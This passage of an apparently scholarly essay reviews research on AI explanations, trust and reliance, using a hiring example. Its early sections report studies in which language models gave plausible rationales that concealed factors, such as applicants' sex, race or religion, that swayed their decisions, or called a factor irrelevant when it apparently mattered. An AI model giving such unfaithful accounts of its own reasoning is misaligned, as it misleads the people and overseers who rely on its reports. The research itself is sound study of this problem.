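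Each of the 63 résumés is weaker evidence on its own. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some of these decisions may have flipped by chance, and in those cases the reasoning left nothing out.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) allow for chance by counting flips in both directions. They had a language model read 30 applications and suggest attributes that might influence a decision. For each attribute, a model then wrote two versions of many applications, one that emphasised the attribute and one that played it down or removed it, and the model under test decided on both. Random flips should favour each version about equally often, so a clear excess in one direction shows that the attribute matters. They counted the influence as hidden if the model under test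 cited the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of flipped cases.

The study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, it found a hidden preference for female candidates in five models and for candidates with Black-sounding names in five, with effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often than others, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by her creditworthiness in the other. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations would find it sensible.

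Models name many of the factors that influence them, and Arcuschin and colleagues dropped many attributes for this reason. Grok 4.1 Fast named factors most often. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But a response can mention a factor without acknowledging its influence. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant, and Arcuschin and colleagues counted this as naming the factor. If the background did affect the decision, that statement would mislead a reader more than leaving the background out.

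The size of these effects depends heavily on the test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the design of such audits can matter about as much as the demographic bias they are meant to measure. Both hiring studies show that a convincing rationale can omit something that influenced the decision, but they used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages should not be applied to current models.

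### Whether the stated reasons do any work

A model's stated reasons might be incomplete but still accurate. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested this with general-knowledge questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers, each with a short profile. When a model said it had rejected an answer because the profile lacked, say, a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence giving one and asked again. If the stated reason mattered, the model should now be more likely to choose that answer.

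Three small open models switched to the rejected answer more often when he added the missing fact to it than when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The difference was not significant for three other models, or when the first three had six answers to choose from instead of four. In the six-answer version, the irrelevant sentence changed more choices when he added it to the rejected answer than to one the model had not mentioned. Some of the switching may therefore be a response to any change in the rejected answer, rather than to the missing fact.

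Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable verdict by measuring how much a model's explanation helps others predict its behaviour. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as patients who might have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other language models then predicted what the first model would say about a real case that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

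> Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, their error rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent, a gain of 25 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

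But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

These findings are compatible with the hiring studies. A rationale that correctly describes how experience and education count will help someone predict most decisions, even if it omits a factor that changes the outcome for three applicants in a hundred. Such a rationale may be good enough for Herbert, who wants to know what the system generally looks for, but it would not reassure April.

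### A true reason can be bad advice

A language model sometimes explains a decision it did not make. For example, a benefits office might decide claims by fixed rules and have a model write the letter explaining the decision. The office can check that explanation against the rules, but a true explanation may still not give the person who receives it what they need.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing in the United States fails because its assets exceed $100,000 and, separately, because it owns a home it could live in. A model's explanation that the assets are too high is correct. The family brings them under the limit, applies again and is refused because of the home. The same can happen under the toy rule. An applicant from P with six years of experience and no degree scores 4 points. If the company tells him that he lacks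 a degree, he can earn one and still fall short with 34 points.

Arunkumar V tested 20 models on rules for benefits and for access to computer systems. When a request broke several rules, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been rejected in 37 per cent of the cases where it gave at least one complete and correct reason. The strongest models named enough for a person to change the outcome in 92 to 99 per cent of these refusals, and the smaller open models did so in 23 to 70 per cent. Asking for every rule that applied helped all the open models that had room to improve.

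The study also suggests that people who check explanations often ask whether an explanation is correct when they should ask whether acting on it would work. Three language models acting as judges rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings hardly separated the helpful explanations from the others. The best judge separated them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

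### Readable models or useful simplifications

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough for people to read directly, such as short lists of rules or point scores, instead of black boxes with separate explanations. A readable model is its own explanation, so there is no second account that could misrepresent it.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a completely faithful stand-in would make the black box readable, so it would no longer need explaining. They infer that every stand-in is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This inference is too strong, because a stand-in can be exact for a limited group. For example, "four points per year plus ten" gives the right score for every graduate from P with up to ten years of experience, but the wrong score for other people.

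April's two attributions would still differ if the model were readable. But if Herbert had the rule, he could calculate both himself instead of depending on the comparison the company chose, which is an advantage when the parties have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues also expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, though they know of no research that has tested this in such a setting.

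How much is lost by using a simple model depends on the input data. Rudin holds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful inputs, such as years of experience. Whole applications are harder to handle. The toy rule gives April no credit for her foreign language or her work abroad, which were among Herbert's reasons for favouring her. Someone would have to turn these into inputs, either by hand or with another black box. The model also becomes harder to read as the list of inputs grows. Páez quotes Lipton's warning that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

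Another response is to keep the black box and accept explanations that are not wholly true. The philosopher Will Fleisher defends explanations of AI systems as idealizations, in the same spirit as Páez's subway map. Páez starts from the traditional view that a scientific explanation must be true, since otherwise discarded theories such as phlogiston would still count as explanations. He thinks black boxes make this standard impossible to meet and turns to philosophers who set a weaker standard for understanding. Some of them require only the central claims to be true, while others drop the truth requirement altogether.

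Whether an explanation is adequate therefore depends on its purpose. Suppose the company explains its system with a simplified rule that leaves out the address. Among the applicants described earlier, this rule gives the right score to the 76 per cent who live outside P. It would help someone who wants to know how many points another year of experience adds, but it is useless to someone looking for bias because it omits the effect of the address. Under this rule, April would have scored 62 points and been invited, but she received no invitation. If the company also decides which purpose the explanation should serve, the problem Bordt and colleagues describe returns.

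A language model's rationale is harder to defend as an idealization than a simplified rule is. Anyone can find where the rule fails by comparing it with the system's scores, but nothing marks where a rationale fails. A rationale's errors may also extend to central issues. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, a change in education made an explanation about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five predictors, and a change in occupation made this about 1.25 times as likely, although these are among the first things a reader would expect an explanation of someone's income to get right. A change in sex, race or age did not make it more likely.

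## When trust in an AI recommendation is reasonable

Suppose the company gives Herbert an explanation that accurately describes the system, and he understands it. He still has to decide whether to follow the system and leave April off the list. To trust it as much as it deserves, he needs to know what it does well and where it goes wrong. He can find this out from an explanation or from a record of the system's past performance.

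### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on a system only means acting on its output, whereas trust is an attitude. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. The definition comes from earlier work on organisations by Mayer and colleagues. Trustworthiness is a property of the party one might trust.

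Reliance, trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. A person may follow a system without trusting it because she is short of time or because all her colleagues follow it. Someone who does trust it may still do the job herself if a mistake would have serious consequences. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, though she was not trustworthy. Conversely, prejudice can keep people from trusting somebody honest and competent.

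People also trust a system to do a particular thing. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls this the contract, which can be any explicit or implicit commitment, such as to be accurate, protect privacy or avoid discrimination. Herbert might trust the toy rule to favour experienced applicants but not to treat neighbourhoods fairly. If a questionnaire asked him whether he trusted "the system", he would not know which of the two to answer about.

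Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk. A loan officer who depends on a credit score will lose money if the score is wrong, but a person who already knows the answer to a question risks nothing by asking a model. They conclude that experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

A system can be more trustworthy for one user than for another. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people who both want a system to classify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90 per cent accuracy. The system is right 95 per cent of the time on light skin and 80 per cent of the time on dark skin, so it meets that standard only for the person with light skin. People's standards also differ. A novice who would do worse alone might accept a system with 85 per cent accuracy, while an expert might insist on 95.

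### What makes trust well founded

Much of this literature draws on Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation. They wanted trust to be calibrated, meaning matched to what the system can do. People become less vigilant when they trust a system too much and disregard good advice when they trust it too little. Lee and See named performance, process and purpose as the three bases of trust. For Herbert, performance is how often the system's choices turn out to be good managers, process is whether its scoring method suits the job, and purpose is whether its makers had the interests of people like him in mind.

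However, trust can match trustworthiness by luck. If Herbert trusts any software with an attractive interface, his trust will be well calibrated whenever the software also happens to be good. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the system got worse but kept its interface, Herbert would trust it just as much, so his trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it before and after making the system better or worse. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

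Reasonable trust rests on good grounds. It differs from calibrated trust, which matches actual trustworthiness, and from warranted trust, which is caused by it. Alemi's patients could presumably assume that somebody had checked her degree. If so, their trust was reasonable, but it was neither calibrated nor warranted, because she was not trustworthy. Herbert would be in the same position if the watchdog had accredited his system by mistake. It would be unfair to ask him for more than good grounds, but the people who supply those grounds can do more, by giving him evidence that would have looked different if the system had been worse.

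Many researchers hoped that explanations would simply make people trust AI systems more. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) point to psychological studies in which explanations did not reliably do so. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports that they call this hope the explainability-trust hypothesis and suggest that explanations may sometimes reveal problems that users would otherwise have missed. If Herbert trusts the toy rule less after seeing the deduction for area P, the explanation has worked, though it would count as a failure in a study that measured only increases in trust. Kästner and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on making systems trustworthy, though ideally people would also trust the systems that deserve it.

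### How people judge a system from cues

People cannot observe an AI system's trustworthiness directly, just as they cannot observe a stranger's intelligence. Schlicker and colleagues draw on psychological research into how people judge one another from cues such as clothes and talkativeness. In their model, judging a system accurately depends on four things.

A cue has to be relevant, which means it varies with the system's trustworthiness. The deduction for area P is highly relevant to whether the toy rule is fair. A humanlike manner is irrelevant, because developers can give one to any system, but it often makes people trust the system more. The cue also has to be available, so the company must be willing to show Herbert the deduction. He then has to detect it, which is harder if the company has put it behind an inconspicuous link. Finally, he has to interpret it correctly and give it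 the right weight. People often get this wrong, and lay people's judgements, for instance, seem to depend more on a few personal experiences with a system than on large-scale test results.

One person's judgement can in turn become a cue for others, such as a colleague's recommendation or a certification label. The watchdog's accreditation was such a cue for Herbert. If the watchdog checked only accuracy, everyone who relies on its label may also overlook unfairness.

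*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns that people can also manipulate cues to win trust that a system does not deserve. Well-meaning designers can do harm too if they assume users assess all the available information perfectly. An explanation is itself a cue. A fluent rationale from a language model might raise Herbert's trust equally whether the system is good or bad, and by Jacovi and colleagues' test that added trust would be unwarranted.

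### Whether trust is owed only to agents

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting an AI system. When a lamp fails, its owner may be disappointed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed, as she might if a friend gave away her secret. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" and review several views of what that factor is. One view is that the trusted person must be moved by goodwill. Hatherley defends another, that relying on someone means predicting that they will do something, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. An AI system has neither goodwill nor obligations, so on either view people can rely on it but cannot trust it.

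A third view of trust requires only a rational estimate that the other party will probably do what one expects. This view can apply to AI systems, but critics such as Ryan reply that it describes only reliance, because it does not explain why people feel betrayed when someone breaks their trust. Some critics also fear that talk of trustworthy AI will let developers shift their responsibility to a machine.

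In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) considers the whole arrangement of software, people and institutions when asking who is being trusted. Cheon uses the philosopher Karen Jones's account, in which a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Software can be competent, but only the people who build, test and run it can respond to being counted on in this way. If the company knew about the deduction for area P and kept it, April could reasonably feel betrayed by the company, but not by the rule.

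That seems the right place for betrayal, but it doesn't answer Herbert's question. Even if he can only rely on the system, not trust it, he needs good grounds for doing so, and these are the same grounds that other writers require for trust. Readers who find the word "trust" out of place here can read it as confident reliance.

### The argument from understanding to reasonable trust

The case for explanations has three premises:

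1. Trust in a system is reasonable only if the person has good grounds for thinking that the system is trustworthy for the task.
2. An explanation shows whether the system relied on relevant considerations.
3. A recipient who grasps this can tell when to follow the system.

If these claims are true, understanding an explanation can make trust reasonable. They do not imply that trust is unreasonable without an explanation, because the grounds for trust could come from elsewhere.

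Reasonable trust needs grounds, but they can be second-hand. Most patients cannot assess a diagnosis themselves, and they reasonably trust a doctor because other people have tested her competence. Jacovi and colleagues similarly accept that experts' opinions of an AI system can give other people warranted trust in it.

The premise about relevant considerations assumes that the explanation is faithful. Durán and Pozzi think this assumption starts a regress. A stand-in model may be wrong or biased, and if developers need a second model to check it, they will need a third to check the second, and so on. They can stop by trusting one of the models without checking it, or by continuing until they reach one that people can check for themselves, but by then the chain may be too long to be useful.

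The regress is less serious than it looks, because nobody needs a second model to explain the toy rule, and people can check a stand-in by comparing its predictions with the system's outputs. But then they accept the stand-in because it has passed tests, and a critic may ask why passing tests would not be enough for the system itself.

Even a faithful explanation may not address what the recipient cares about. According to Jacovi and colleagues, understanding a system's reasoning supports trust only when that reasoning matches the person's prior idea of how the decision should be made. For instance, if someone believes that the number of commas in a text should make no difference, an accurate and easy-to-follow explanation will not help them unless it shows whether commas matter. Someone who doesn't know what good reasoning in the field looks like cannot gain this kind of trust even from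 a small decision tree.

The last premise, that the recipient can tell when to follow the system, works well for the toy rule. The 20-point deduction for area P changes the outcome only for residents who score between 30 and 49 points, because they would reach 50 without it. If Herbert considers the deduction unjustified, he should look again at these residents' applications, including April's. The deduction gives him no reason to doubt the system's other decisions.

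Jacovi and colleagues describe a system that is no more accurate than a coin toss but can still be useful to someone who knows when it is right. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 applicants, and is right about 45 of the 50 graduates but only 5 of the 50 non-graduates, for a total of 50 right answers. A person who knew this pattern would accept its answers about graduates, reverse the rest, and be right 90 times. An explanation might reveal the pattern, but a table of past results for each group would show it more directly.

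A system can also reach a wrong answer from considerations that seem relevant. Durán and Pozzi discuss a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a system classified as having a low income. He had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 were reported as having low incomes. A report on each input's influence showed that the main factors were his marital status, relationship and education. This would remove the suspicion that the classification was based mainly on his ethnicity or country of origin, but it would not show whether his income was in fact low.

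### A tested record instead of an explanation

It is reasonable to take a pill even if nobody knows how it works, as long as trials have shown that it is safe and effective and people know when to take it. Cheon uses this example to present the rival view that a tested record of reliability is enough for reasonable trust. London defended that view for medicine in 2019. According to Cheon, he argued that putting explainability ahead of reliability is misguided and that the demand for explanations is unwarranted.

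Durán developed a similar position, computational reliabilism, which he and Jongsma applied to medical AI in 2021. It holds that beliefs from a reliable process are better justified than beliefs from an unreliable one, and that people can establish an algorithm's reliability without examining its internal workings. An algorithm counts as reliable if it consistently produces outputs of scientific value more often than not. Taken literally, this definition would accept an algorithm with 51 good outputs in 100. That is far too few for a cancer test, so any sensible version has to require greater reliability when errors could do more harm.

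The evidence for reliability comes from three sources. The first is technical performance, including how developers collected the data and tested the system. The second is the science behind the system, such as the medical knowledge in its training material. The third is scrutiny by other researchers and the public. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug discovery system that identified baricitinib as a promising drug against the effects of COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues then warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system advised caution in those cases. Doctors could therefore learn when not to follow the recommendation, even though nobody had explained how the system arrived at it.

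These sources are largely independent, so a mistake in one need not undermine the others. But Durán and Pozzi admit that researchers rarely have all the relevant evidence about a system. Researchers may then give too much weight to the few indicators they do have.

### What a record leaves out

A system's good record justifies trust only if the tests behind it were good. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a system because of its past behaviour amounts to trusting the way people evaluated it. The answers used to score the tests must be correct, the test cases must resemble the cases to come, conditions must not change much, and the measure of success must reflect what people trust the system to do.

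An AI system can become less accurate when conditions change. Schlicker and colleagues mention a virus detection system that loses accuracy as a virus mutates, even though its program stays the same. The system's track record shows this decline only after mistakes have accumulated. A doctor who knows which features of the virus the system relies on might foresee the problem as soon as she hears that those features have changed.

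An average can also hide a system's accuracy in the cases that matter to a particular person. If 80 of every 100 patients have light skin, the melanoma system is correct for 76 of them and for 16 of the 20 with dark skin. Its overall accuracy is then 92 per cent, which would mislead a patient with dark skin who wanted at least 90. Its developers could publish separate figures for each group, but more specific groups contain fewer past cases. The record may contain nobody with April's combination of experience, degree, language and work abroad.

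Durán and Pozzi also ask whether doctors may go on relying on a generally reliable system after it misses one patient's cancer. Under computational reliabilism, the system still counts as reliable. A single miss is weak evidence against a system that everybody expected to make some mistakes. It would be more worrying if the patient differed from the people in the tests in a way the doctor could have noticed had she known what information the system was using.

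Mistaken rejections are also usually harder to detect in hiring than in medicine. A laboratory can often establish whether a tumour was malignant, but if the company turns April away, it will never learn how she would have done in the job. Suppose the system recommends 10 of 100 applicants, the company hires them over the years, and 8 become good managers. The company still doesn't know how the other 90 would have done, and its record would be the same even if 40 of them would have been excellent.

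These gaps show that a record is not always enough, but an explanation does not fill all of them. The company cannot learn from an explanation how April would have performed, for example. A reliabilist can also propose better tests. The company could repeat its evaluation every year, publish results by group, and hire a few people whom the system rejected to see how they do. Where correct answers become available quickly and new cases resemble old ones, such tests will probably give better grounds for trust than any current explanation. Explanations add most where the tests are missing or the case is unusual, and then only if the recipient knows the subject well enough to see what is wrong.

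Cheon objects to the reliability view because, in some decisions, people are entitled to a fair procedure as well as an accurate result. Durán and Pozzi cite a neural network that reportedly distinguished photographs of criminals from those of other people with 95 per cent accuracy. Even if that figure were right, a judge could not justly sentence someone because of the curve of his mouth, so the basis for a decision can matter apart from its accuracy.

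Cheon goes too far in adding that nobody can tell whether an opaque system's decisions are acceptable. As Bordt and colleagues argued, an examiner with access to the system can test its decisions directly. But the test will cover only the forms of unfairness the examiner thought of, and no system can satisfy every common measure of fairness at once. Cheon also accepts that accuracy may justifiably come before explanation in medical diagnosis, the field London was writing about, so the two disagree less about medicine than they first appear to.

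### Trust where explanation runs out

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that people sometimes need trust because an explanation cannot be reached, even when both sides are honest, rational and eager to succeed. They therefore question the assumption that explanation comes before trust.

In their model, the explainer has a network of concepts, and the listener already shares some of them. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a shared concept and connect the new idea to it. She does not know in advance which concepts they share, so she tries one after another. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the average number of attempts is:

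> Expected attempts = concepts in the explainer's network ÷ (shared concepts + 1)

If an explainer has 1,000 concepts to choose from and the listener shares 99 of them, the explainer needs 10 attempts on average to find a shared one. If they share only 9, the average rises to 100. Each failure also gives both sides reason to think they have less in common than they hoped, so it can be rational to give up even though a good explanation exists. Truong and colleagues imagine an engineer explaining a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to a doctor. Doctors are familiar with seeking second opinions, so that would be a good place to start. If the engineer starts with the mathematics instead, the consultation may end before they discuss second opinions.

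Real explanations probably fail more often than those in the model, where the listener accepts any chain of connections, however long. But a failed explanation does not make trust reasonable, or even inevitable, because Herbert could ignore the system. If he uses it, he needs other grounds for trusting it, and the obvious one is its record in tests. The argument therefore supports London and Durán more than it supports those who want an explanation for every decision.

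Truong and colleagues themselves call trust an inferior substitute. Someone who accepts a result on trust cannot connect it with what she already knows, so she cannot easily adapt it to a new case or explain it to anyone else. They also worry about language models that give convincing but spurious explanations. People might come to trust such a model early on and then stop asking for explanations.

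### Why less overreliance is not yet better judgement

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, draw on an "anti-monitoring" account of trust, in which trusting a system means relying on it without checking it. Explanations can help people judge how much monitoring a system needs. But if Herbert studied an explanation for every applicant before deciding whether to follow the ranking, he would still be monitoring the system, so on this account he would not yet trust it.

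Studies of reliance usually measure how well people judge individual recommendations. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such experimental studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. According to a definition they quote, a person relies appropriately if she can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

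Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user always follows it. Another reads the explanations and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 12 of the 80 right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives her the right one, so she gets 76 right, four fewer than the user who always follows the system.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final decisions right |
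|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Rejects some answers | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |

The second user overrelied on the system in 12 cases instead of 20. A study that reported only overreliance would count the explanations as a success, even though she made four more mistakes than the person who followed the system blindly.

She has some ability to spot errors, since she rejects 40 per cent of the wrong answers and only 15 per cent of the right ones. But there are four right answers for every wrong one, so her rejections would help only if she rejected wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones. With a system that is right 95 times in 100, it would have to be more than 19 times the rate. With a system that is right only 60 times in 100, she would do better than the system, because she would accept 51 of its right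 answers and reject 16 of its wrong ones, for a total of 67 correct decisions.

Raees and Papangelis say that always following even a highly accurate system is not appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. They are partly right, since a person who always complies can never do better than the system and will not notice if it gets worse. But in the example, her decisions are still right more often than those of the user who tries to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so a study also has to report how often the final decisions are right.

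The count also gives every mistake equal weight. If the 8 errors that the second user corrected were unfair rejections like April's, and her 12 new mistakes each led to an unnecessary interview, she may have made the better set of decisions. Her corrections outweigh her new mistakes if each correction matters more than one and a half times as much as each new mistake.

An explanation increases the number of right decisions only if more than half of the answers it leads a user to reject are wrong. With an accurate system, an explanation that only made Herbert more sceptical in general would not achieve this. If he rejected a quarter of all the system's answers at random, he would correct 5 errors but lose 20 right answers, and end up with 65 right decisions.

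## Experiments on explanations and reliance

An explanation can make people follow an AI system more often or less often without improving their decisions. To measure these effects, researchers give several groups the same cases and advice, show explanations to some of the groups, and compare what people decide. Many also ask participants how much they trust the system, but only the decisions show whether people rely on it.

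### Models that people can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured understanding as well as reliance. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

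In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. They also rated their confidence in those predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they did not follow the predictions any more closely. Doing so would have helped them, because participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

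The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether participants could spot a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could read the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than those who saw only the prediction. That apartment was invented and had no true price, but the other was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. There, too, participants who saw the formula made less accurate estimates than those who saw only the prediction, and participants who had no model were the most accurate. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results.

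This is probably because the formula took people's attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out the unusual layouts, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Herbert could likewise work through April's 42 points so carefully that he forgets to ask what the rule leaves out, such as her work abroad.

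### Explanations that make people agree

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the system in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would have improved their score, whether or not it helped them understand the recommendations.

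Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, of whom about 100 in each condition completed the task. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. One group saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage showing how likely the recommendation was to be right. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews or written justifications for the logic questions. The system was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, and participants earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90 per cent right, so they could not earn it by always agreeing with the system.

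On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either they or the system alone. Adding highlighted words left them at 88 per cent. On average, explanations brought no significant improvement over showing confidence in any of the three tasks. But for beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its recommendations in both cases.

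Book reviews were a partial exception. When the system was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to a human reader, so participants learned to be wary.

To test whether the problem was the quality of the explanations, Bansal and colleagues had experts write some of them. More participants found the expert explanations useful (53 per cent against 38 per cent on the beer reviews), but their decisions were not significantly better. The researchers also tried highlighting words that supported the opposite answer, either always or only when the system's confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

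Participants' accounts suggest why. In the answers the researchers analysed, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the system's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlighted words to get through the reviews faster.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency is involuntary or a choice.

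### Making people think, and making it cheaper to check

Cognitive forcing functions are design features meant to reduce overreliance by making people work on a case before they can accept the system's advice. For example, the company's software could require Herbert to choose his own three applicants before it shows him the system's list. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such features reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did.

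They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chose its software by asking employees which version they preferred could therefore get the one that led to worse decisions. The features most helped people who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Earlier research had found that such people already get the most out of demanding software.

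Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found a similar pattern. They list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, and explanations based on examples or features among those that had no effect. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the studies, often doing tasks in which they had no expertise or personal stake, so these findings may not apply to an experienced hiring manager.

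Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. They therefore dispute the idea that overreliance is an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. Suppose a system is wrong about one applicant in five, and Herbert catches half of its mistakes when he checks. He then corrects one decision for every ten he checks. If each check takes ten minutes, he spends 100 minutes per corrected decision, and may reasonably prefer to accept the occasional mistake. An explanation that cut each check to one minute would reduce that time to ten minutes, but one that took ten minutes to read would save him no time.

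The researchers tested this account with mazes in which a simulated AI suggested the exit. They varied how much effort it took to work through the problem and how much participants gained by doing so. Explanations reduced overreliance in some situations, so the earlier failures do not generalise to every task. But a maze is an especially favourable case, because anyone who traces a marked path can see whether it reaches the exit.

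### What the pooled studies can show

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. They selected the studies from 1,305 search results published between 2017 and 2024, and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This means that differences in one account for about 4 per cent of the differences in the other.

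The average also combines very different results. Judging by the variation between studies that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the result mainly concerns stated trust. It does not show whether participants followed good advice and rejected bad advice, or whether the systems deserved trust. The inclusion criteria also did not require studies to assign explanations at random, so part of the correlation may arise because people who already trust a system find it easier to understand.

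Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied performance instead, pooling 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and combinations tended to gain when people alone outperformed the system. This fits Bansal and colleagues' criticism of the early studies. But the average provides little evidence about the effect of explanations, which researchers can isolate only by comparing people who received the same advice with and without an explanation.

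Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, which reports two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. After seeing an AI prediction, they could revise their estimate. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, either in general (made with SHAP) or for that couple (made with LIME). Independently of the chart, some participants learned each couple's actual decision after revising their estimate.

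The measure was the weight of advice, meaning how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's:

> Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40 per cent, sees a prediction of 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice measures reliance, although Ahn and colleagues call it behavioural trust.

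Learning the outcomes raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations raised it by about half as much or less. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, and the result depended on how the researchers handled cases where the first estimate was already close to the AI's. Neither kind of explanation made the final estimates more accurate.

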